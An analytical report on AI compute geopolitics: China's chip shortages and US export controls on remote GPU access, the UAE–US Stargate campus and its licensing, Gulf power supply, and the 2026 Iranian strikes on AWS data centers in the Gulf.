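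Electricity can make up for weaker chips to some extent. A developer with plenty of power can use inefficient chips that a US company might retire, and can connect more of them to compensate for their lower speed. Huawei did this to build CloudMatrix, a system faster than Nvidia's. But each weak chip still takes up factory capacity. The AI Futures Project notes that CloudMatrix needs about twice the area of silicon wafer and twice the area of memory to match Nvidia's performance. Chinese companies are short of both, so making up for weak chips by using more of them takes more of these scarce supplies.

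Domestic production cannot fill the gap quickly. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes chips less efficiently than TSMC and with more defects, partly because export controls prevent it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The CloudMatrix that SemiAnalysis examined relied on wafers from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung. A version made entirely in China would probably need even more wafer area for the same compute.

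Part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time, and for equivalent chips. Exports to China may not exceed half the processing performance that the seller ships to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That limit would still have allowed a large supply, but the Chinese government made companies seek its approval to buy the chips. As of spring 2026, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China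 AI Race*.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers have also used advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. Those machines run on those countries' electricity, so some of the best computing used by Chinese companies has not drawn on China's power surplus.

US rules did not prevent this. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented them to a Chinese one, this requirement did not apply, because the exporter was not shipping to a Chinese company.

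A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses rentals directly. It aims to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments through remote computing in third countries, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
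- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each.
- The limit applies to one data center or to several that work together as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among linked sites.
- The rule also applies when the owner of chips already abroad transfers them or starts using them for Chinese customers.
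- Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing access to future exports.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for US-based companies.

The threshold of 12 million units is low, equal to about 750 H100s. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000 units. Together, the 750 chips would draw less than a megawatt. In 100 days at 40% of top speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of a typical recent frontier training run.

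The rule leaves at least one gap. Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### What Chinese developers expect

The first effects came within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a recent Blackwell chip, $150 million would have paid for about 2,400 chips for a year. Moonshot had been looking for more Blackwell chips since at least July because it planned to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than the last (Chen 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

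Suppliers also reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The rental price fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese customers but could have other causes.

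Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but thinks the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with Z.ai say it had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November and then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

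Chips are only part of the reason. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using US models' output to offset the chip controls (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and one of the sources said this had already delayed GLM-5.5 before the rule took effect, so it is hard to tell how much of any slowdown in 2027 will come from the rule.

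The forecasts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's describes the worst case. Chinese companies have also made their models more efficient. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

### Two views of the long run

The AI Futures Project thinks that compute decides the AI race and that demand for energy follows from demand for chips. It expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. It thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays weak, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment. The group accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive AI advances come in the 2030s.

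Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that denying China chips cannot offset its other strengths, including its huge additions of generating capacity. His best evidence is that the gap between the leading US and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while export controls were tightening. He also argues that the controls push China to develop its own chips sooner.

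The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because during those years Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad and train their models on US models' answers (distillation). Graylin doubts that distillation explains much, since about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. US companies and the US government are now restricting both practices, so the next year or so will test how much they mattered. If Chinese models stay two or three months behind through 2027, Graylin is probably right that chip controls do little, but if the gap widens to a year, the AI Futures Project's view will look more plausible.

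Neither result would be much evidence about electricity, which can become an advantage only when China has enough chips to use it. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, the generating capacity other than wind and solar that China added in 2025 alone could run nearly 60 million H100-equivalents, about forty times the compute of Colossus 2. China is unlikely to have that many chips for years, so its AI companies will run short of chips before they run short of power.

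The outcome therefore depends on whether Chinese chip production grows before the United States solves its own power problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that waiting a year costs a 100 MW US data center about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Cheap power alone would give China only a modest advantage. China would gain more from connecting new sites a year or two sooner than US companies can, once Chinese factories can make enough chips to fill those sites.

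## What did the Gulf states and the United States trade?

The Gulf states offered money, electricity and a promise to avoid Chinese AI in exchange for American chips and the cloud companies that know how to run them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) struck the largest deal, in May 2025. By December 2026 it had two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, enough for 200 MW of computing, but its main AI company's permission to import chips freely expires in April 2027.

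### What each side brought

The case for the Gulf usually starts with energy. Soliman (2025) notes in *From Crude to Compute*, a Middle East Institute report, that the six Gulf monarchies hold 21.4% of the world's natural gas reserves, and argues that cheap, plentiful power gives them a lasting advantage over Europe. They also own four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. These funds can commit billions without a parliamentary budget vote.

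Cheap electricity is probably the least valuable part of the Gulf states' offer. A 1 GW site and its electricity cost roughly $5.9 billion a year. If Gulf power cost half as much as US power, the site's owner would save about $0.35 billion of that, or 6%. Opening the site four weeks sooner would be worth slightly more than a year of those savings.

Speed would therefore matter more, but Abu Dhabi has not built faster than Texas. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the first two buildings took about 18 months, compared with about 16 months for the first building at Abilene. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost $37.9 billion, the same cost per unit of IT power that it estimates for Abilene.

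The Gulf states can also offer money, which developers badly need. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to pay for the buildings for the first gigawatt, and Gulf funds also invest directly in US developers. In November 2026 the funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

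The American side of the trade was harder to replace. China could not export chips equal to Nvidia's in large numbers, and the Gulf had little experience running clusters of this size. The United States is also the region's main military partner. It keeps troops in the UAE, which it named a Major Defense Partner in 2024.

### The May 2025 agreement

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes 5 GW of data centers on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), more than four times the power of the Abilene site. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the US project.

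G42 leads the project through Khazna, its data center company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

OpenAI is the main user of Stargate UAE. The US and UAE governments reserved the campus's compute for US hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and for approved cloud providers. By October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip designers about joining, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

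In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first promise is a real concession, since China is the UAE's largest trading partner. But G42 had already made part of that break in 2024, when it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Next Web.

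The UAE promised to invest in US sites at least as large as those in the UAE. In July 2026 it reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The statement doesn't specify an amount or how to count a site that the UAE only partly finances. At Abilene's cost, matching the whole Abu Dhabi campus would take about $130 billion. The UAE can easily claim to have kept its promise so far, because the Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm MGX is a founding partner of Stargate, which has about 1.2 GW running in the United States compared with 0.2 GW of buildings in Abu Dhabi.

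The larger totals that officials quote are hard to use because they can't all measure the same thing. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of US investment, more than twice its yearly economic output. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) values existing Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Yet Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that in 2025 the head of Abu Dhabi's national oil company announced a plan to raise the country's US portfolio to $440 billion over a decade.

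### The first 200 MW

The partners first promised 200 MW by the end of 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, moved the target up to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target was again the end of the year. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings were complete.

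The project has therefore roughly met its original date, although finished buildings can stand idle for a while, as two at Abilene did.

Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is a sixth of the compute of Colossus 2 in late November and two and a half times that of Huawei's site at Horinger. Epoch AI projected a full gigawatt for January 2028, but it made that projection before the Iran war. The first gigawatt should go ahead with extra protection against air attack, while the UAE will probably spread the other four gigawatts across the country.

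### Permission to import the chips

Abu Dhabi could approve a building site quickly, but the chips needed approval from Washington. When the campus deal was signed, the UAE was on a US list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country on it.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and sorted countries into three groups: those that could buy without limit, those with a cap, and those that could buy none. The UAE was in the capped group.

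The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the campus unveiling, that it would repeal the rule, and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that this would let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as before. But the government had not formally repealed the rule by July 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), by the US law firm Covington. The UAE also still needed licences because of the missile list.

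Those licences took six months. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, the campus made little progress after the signing while the two governments worked out security conditions. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each could buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If each chip used about 2 kilowatts, as in Nvidia's previous system, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, a third of Stargate UAE's first phase.

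The wait for chips probably didn't delay the campus's opening. The UAE announced in June 2026 that the first batch had arrived, according to Mujtaba in *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, but the buildings were not ready until December.

A rule in force since 10 July 2026 took the UAE off the missile list and let named organisations receive AI chips there without a licence.

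| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | State-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or win a new approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Yes | Also covers their subsidiaries |
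| MGX | No | The US government intends to review applications favourably |
| Anyone else | No | Can apply for approval, with a decision due in 30 days |

The favourable treatment of MGX drew criticism because MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

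To get past its deadline, G42's executives have already held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. The July rule sets no end date for the government agencies or the US companies, so The Next Web's argument that each Emirati concession has won only temporary permission applies to G42 but not to them. If G42 lost its approval, OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for Stargate UAE.

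### Who checks

The licence-free treatment applies only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list. A customer that rents computing time over the internet usually doesn't count as an end user, so this condition alone wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting the chips. For the campus, the two governments promised to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a cloud company verifies its clients' identities. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access also applies to the campus, but the UAE is not among the five countries where the rule requires a licence regardless of the customer.

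Three groups could notice a violation. US export control officers work in the UAE and monitor shipments. The American companies that operate the data centers can see who is using them. G42 runs its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, and in February 2026 it added monitoring built to US specifications to its data centers. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that G42 and its US partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a live display that several parties share.

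The last check is the weakest because the UAE's national security adviser controls the company that runs it. It will be most useful where US officials can see the data themselves.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's but further from completion. Soliman reports that Humain plans 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. Nvidia has agreed to supply it with up to 600,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The November 2025 approval covered only about 6% of that maximum. The July rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain has no comparable exemption.

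In September 2026 Humain and its partner DataVolt began building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain also chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a separate 6 GW campus. That month the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 100 MW, and 6 GW would cost around $156 billion. Amazon has separately committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh.

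Qatar has contributed mostly money. Its sovereign wealth fund has a $20 billion data center partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield, which Brookfield says will go ahead despite the war. In January 2026 Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on compute, minerals and energy, according to MEES, an energy news service.

### Is there enough electricity?

The Gulf as a whole could power its announced projects. CSIS puts the combined target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8 to 10 GW. Running constantly, that capacity would use 70 to 88 TWh a year, or 9 to 12% of the electricity the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023.

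The UAE would find it harder. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculated that UAE data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025, roughly 2% of the country's electricity, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), which implies national use of about 150 TWh. If the campus's 5 GW refers to IT power, the site would need 6 to 7 GW in all. At 60 to 80% of capacity, it would use 32 to 49 TWh a year, between a fifth and a third of the national total, which is consistent with Zanon's figure.

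The Commerce Department's 2025 announcement listed nuclear, solar and gas power as the campus's sources. The UAE has one nuclear plant, Barakah, with four reactors and 5.3 GW of capacity. At 90% output it produces about 42 TWh a year, close to what the finished campus would need, but homes and businesses already use that electricity. If the campus contracted for Barakah's power, other customers would need electricity from another source, as with US deals to buy power from working reactors.

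Neighbouring countries can't make up the shortfall either. The cables connecting the six Gulf grids carry at most 1.2 GW and are mainly for emergencies. Soliman cites an IEA projection that the Gulf will add 40 GW of renewable capacity by 2028. Desert solar farms produce on average about a quarter of their capacity, so 40 GW of solar would average about 10 GW, spread over six countries and available at night only with batteries. New gas plants would need turbines from the same manufacturers that supply US developers, and the wait for large models is the same three to four years.

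The first gigawatt is much easier to supply, since it would add only 4 to 7% to national demand. The UAE's electricity demand peaks in summer because of air conditioning, so plants that it needs in August stand partly idle in January. A campus that used less power on the hottest afternoons could run on much of that spare capacity, as flexible data centers could in the United States.

The Gulf's energy advantage therefore depends on building new power plants quickly. The UAE has the money and can approve plants faster than a US state can, but it has not yet shown that it can quickly build enough for 5 GW.

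### Training or inference?

The campus's announced purpose is mostly inference. In its announcement, the Commerce Department promoted fast service to the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. G42 has also described the campus's role as "low-latency inferencing", according to Dubai Eye's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

The main reasons to build data centers in the Gulf are available power, Gulf money and the wish of governments and banks to keep their data in the country. Latency, the delay while data travels, is a weak reason because a signal takes only about 65 milliseconds each way even over 13,000 kilometres of cable, roughly the distance from the Gulf to Texas.

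Stargate UAE could technically be used for training. If its first 200 MW ran for 100 days at 40% of top speed, it could perform almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times a typical recent frontier run. Soliman's vision for the Gulf includes training frontier models. But OpenAI has larger sites in the United States, and by 2028 the biggest US sites should have about twice the power of Stargate UAE. Emirati developers are unlikely to need a frontier-sized run soon. Independent researchers told DW that Jais, the UAE's Arabic model, gave "surprisingly poor" results and that its developers had overstated the performance of a newer reasoning model, K2 Think.

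### Who depends on whom

The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would probably meet only a small part of US demand for data center power, although supporters argue that the United States needs the Gulf because it cannot build power plants fast enough at home. Epoch AI expects US data centers to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, and the entire campus would equal 6 to 17% of that. The campus also helps only if US companies have chips they can't power. While memory limits the world's supply of AI chips, each chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for a site elsewhere, so the Gulf adds most to total compute when American sites are delayed.

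The argument about China is stronger. Huawei opened a data center in Riyadh in 2023 and is looking for customers in the Middle East. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, told a Semafor conference that the United States should court allies that might otherwise move towards China. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that the chance to do so may be shrinking as Chinese chips improve. Once a Gulf company has built its data centers and trained its engineers on Nvidia systems, switching to Huawei would be slow and expensive.

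Critics worry mainly about control, because the UAE can inspect, tax or seize anything on its territory and could threaten to cut the power. Its leverage over OpenAI is limited for now, since Stargate's US sites should supply more than 9 GW by 2029, compared with 1 GW in Abu Dhabi. A seizure would also end the supply of new chips, and the chips the UAE held would quickly lose value. With efficiency improving by 40% a year, three-year-old chips use about 2.7 times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. Winter-Levy, who co-wrote Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition*, told Arab News that Gulf states "will still remain dependent on foreign technology for the foreseeable future".

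The risk to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is different because a thief needs to copy them only once. Limiting Abu Dhabi to inference, which means using trained models to answer requests, would not remove this risk because the data center would still have to hold the weights. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 6 terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on one hard drive. The United States could punish a theft by stopping chip exports, but it could not undo the theft. OpenAI could keep its best models out of Abu Dhabi, but that would make the site less useful to the company and its Emirati customers.

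On balance, the UAE depends more on the United States than the United States does on the UAE, and the April 2027 deadline shows how far Washington is willing to use that dependence. If G42 sells a majority stake to American investors, it will probably keep its chips, but the UAE will have given up control of the company it chose to make the country an AI power.

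## What did the Iran war show about building data centers abroad?

In 2026 Iranian drones knocked Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE offline for more than six months, and Amazon could not recover some of the data they held. Construction in the Gulf has continued, but the UAE is reconsidering its plan to put 5 GW on one campus. The war also closed the sea route for much of the world's liquefied natural gas, which raised power prices in Asia and Europe but did little visible harm to the AI build-out.

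### The strikes

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that drones hit two data centers in the UAE before sunrise on 1 March. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

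Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The strikes hit ordinary cloud data centers, not AI training sites. But the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence work. Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to find out how such centers support the enemy's military. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn found no confirmation that the strikes affected US military computing.

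RUSI thinks Iran very probably aimed at the UAE sites, because the drones are accurate enough to hit something as large as a data center. It doubts that Iran knew whether any military work ran there. It thinks Iran more likely wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to use up the region's air defences.

After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In April a second strike in Bahrain took Amazon's whole operation there offline. Atalan reports in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that shrapnel from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai. Iran's armed forces also released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden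 from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

### How long recovery took

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, the damage spread across several zones, more than this design could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

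On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). An AI developer could also protect its models by copying them elsewhere, since even a very large model fits on a hard drive. But it could not keep a spare gigawatt of chips, so it would lose computing time if a training site were attacked, even if it lost no data.

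### Redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of its six anonymous sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were considering:

- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones' electronics
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
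- building some data centers underground
- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast

The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

G42, which leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards, which does not rule out the changes Reuters described. Both accounts fit what has happened since, as the first two buildings were finished in December, roughly on the original schedule, and the reported redesign mostly concerns the other four gigawatts.

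### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and shipping through it mostly stopped when the war began. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?*, published on 10 April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that if the strait stayed closed for many more months, the build-out of computing power might slow but would not collapse.

The closure cut off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), the form in which tankers carry natural gas. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas. US prices barely moved because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not buy more of it.

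The chipmaker TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 8% of Taiwan's total. The electricity cost about $3 billion, under 3% of TSMC's revenue. Its operating margin is above 50%, so it would still make a profit if its power price rose tenfold. Rationing is a greater danger than price, but Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chip factories.

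Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers. The Gulf, mainly Qatar, supplies about a third of the world's helium, and the semiconductor industry uses about 24% of the world's supply, by one estimate. The two-thirds produced elsewhere could therefore cover the industry's needs if chipmakers could outbid hospitals and other buyers and arrange delivery.

An Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at US prices and rents for over $15,000, so finished data centers would keep running even if power prices rose. Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built. A 70% rise in power prices would add about 8% to total costs, based on estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and somewhat more in countries where electricity was already expensive.

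Epoch AI considered the threat to Gulf investment in AI the most important direct effect of the war. That investment has reportedly reached $300 billion, and most of the money comes from oil. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still export more than 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, but about 20 million used to pass through it. Still, the Gulf invests only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while worldwide capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion.

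### How the forecast held up

The closure lasted long enough to test the forecast. Only 15 loaded LNG tankers left the Gulf between the start of the war and mid-June, according to *Gulf LNG carriers plan Hormuz departure as US-Iran deal nears* (Gnana and Rahman, 2026). Iran lifted its blockade that month after extending a ceasefire, then declared the strait shut again on 20 June in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). An attack on a Qatari tanker on 7 July interrupted Qatar's shipments until the end of the month. LNG traffic began to recover in September, but gCaptain's *LNG Trade Through Hormuz Extends Rebound Despite Shipping Risks* (2026) still described the region's customers as "energy-starved" in early October.

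Meanwhile, the largest American sites kept growing. Colossus 2 in Memphis grew from 946 MW of IT power in June to 1,246 MW in late November, so chips were still arriving in large numbers. Amazon committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). About $18 billion of the spending it announced that year was for Louisiana. Gulf funds were still discussing an investment in OpenAI in November.

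The forecast is harder to check for Europe and Asia, where a company can drop a planned site without announcing it. Scarce helium may have contributed to the memory shortage, since two of the three main manufacturers are South Korean, but growing demand for AI chips is probably enough to explain it.

### Does the case for the Gulf survive?

In a May analysis for the Middle East Institute, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's main advantages, which are long-term state funding, cheap energy and a location near users in South Asia and East Africa. He notes that South Korea and Taiwan built strategic industries under military threat, and expects the Gulf to do the same.

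The comparison only partly works, because Taiwan has its own chip companies while the Gulf depends on American companies that can build elsewhere. Soliman accepts that these companies tolerate less risk than Gulf governments and that some were waiting to see how the war ended. He argues that they have less to lose because the Gulf states often pay for the buildings. The Gulf's energy advantage is also disputed. Epoch AI cites a researcher at GovAI, a British research organisation, who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

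Soliman also thinks defending data centers is feasible, because air defences stopped about 95% of Iran's drones and 93% of its ballistic missiles up to 6 May. But 253 drones and 150 missiles got through. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting past the defences, an attacker that sends 20 at one site has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once. The defences may do better around a site with its own interceptors, but an attacker can send more drones.

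CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the war, warned that the United States would make itself dependent on infrastructure its adversaries could attack. It cited a 2019 drone attack that disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The strikes on AWS soon showed that data centers could be targets too. Dependence is a smaller concern for now, because the Gulf holds only a small part of the computing power that American AI companies use. It would matter much more if a developer came to rely on several gigawatts there.

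Investment decisions since the strikes support Soliman's view that building will continue. Brookfield kept its partnership with Qatar, and Humain began work on its Oxagon campus in September. G42's group is about to deliver a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj. In December another Emirati company, Centix Global AI, signed a framework agreement for the first part of a planned 200 MW campus at Al-Ain, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

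However, most of these projects have Gulf owners or began before the war, and a framework agreement doesn't guarantee construction. They are therefore weak evidence of whether foreign companies would start a large new project there with their own money. AWS has promised to replace its damaged equipment in the UAE but has given no date. Some customers have looked elsewhere. Atalan reports that Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW within a couple of weeks. Atalan expects delays and more backup sites abroad rather than a retreat from the Gulf, which best fits the evidence so far.

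### Siting as a defence decision

A gigawatt data center is an easy target. Its owner cannot move it, and anyone who buys satellite images can watch it being built. Cooling units, transformers and often gas turbines stand outdoors, so an attacker can shut the site down without hitting the chips. Large transformers take about two and a half years to replace, and each idle year at a 1 GW site wastes about $5.2 billion of capital. Losing the transformers could therefore cost about $13 billion unless the owner had spares or could borrow some.

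The risk of a wartime shutdown can outweigh savings on electricity. Halving the power price would save a 1 GW site about $0.35 billion a year. A 7% yearly chance of a year-long shutdown would cancel that saving, even before counting the cost of insurance and air defences.

International law gives owners limited protection. A data center that serves only civilians is not a lawful target, but one that also does military work can be, if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell the two apart, because cloud companies don't publish their clients' names and can move work between sites. A host state's alliances may matter more than the law. The UAE's partnership with Washington helped it get American chips, but it also put American bases and companies within Iran's reach.

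Dispersal limits how much an attacker can destroy at once. If the UAE splits 5 GW evenly among ten sites, losing one site removes a tenth of that capacity. A single campus already has some of this protection, because one drone will not destroy all of its separate buildings. Dispersal helps most against the loss of something the buildings share, such as a main substation or a gas pipeline, though duplicating those on one campus might be cheaper.

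Ten sites also need ten grid connections and ten sets of spare equipment. Soliman recommends spreading sites out and considering giving them their own air defences, but these recommendations conflict because every new site would need another set of interceptors. Without their own defences, the sites would rely on the national air defence system, which let about one drone in twenty through. More sites would also give any future international inspectors more places to visit.

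Spreading data centers out does less harm to the computing itself. The Abu Dhabi campus is mostly for inference, which runs well on separate sites. A training run across several sites needs fast cables between them, which would cost little compared with the buildings but would give an attacker another target.

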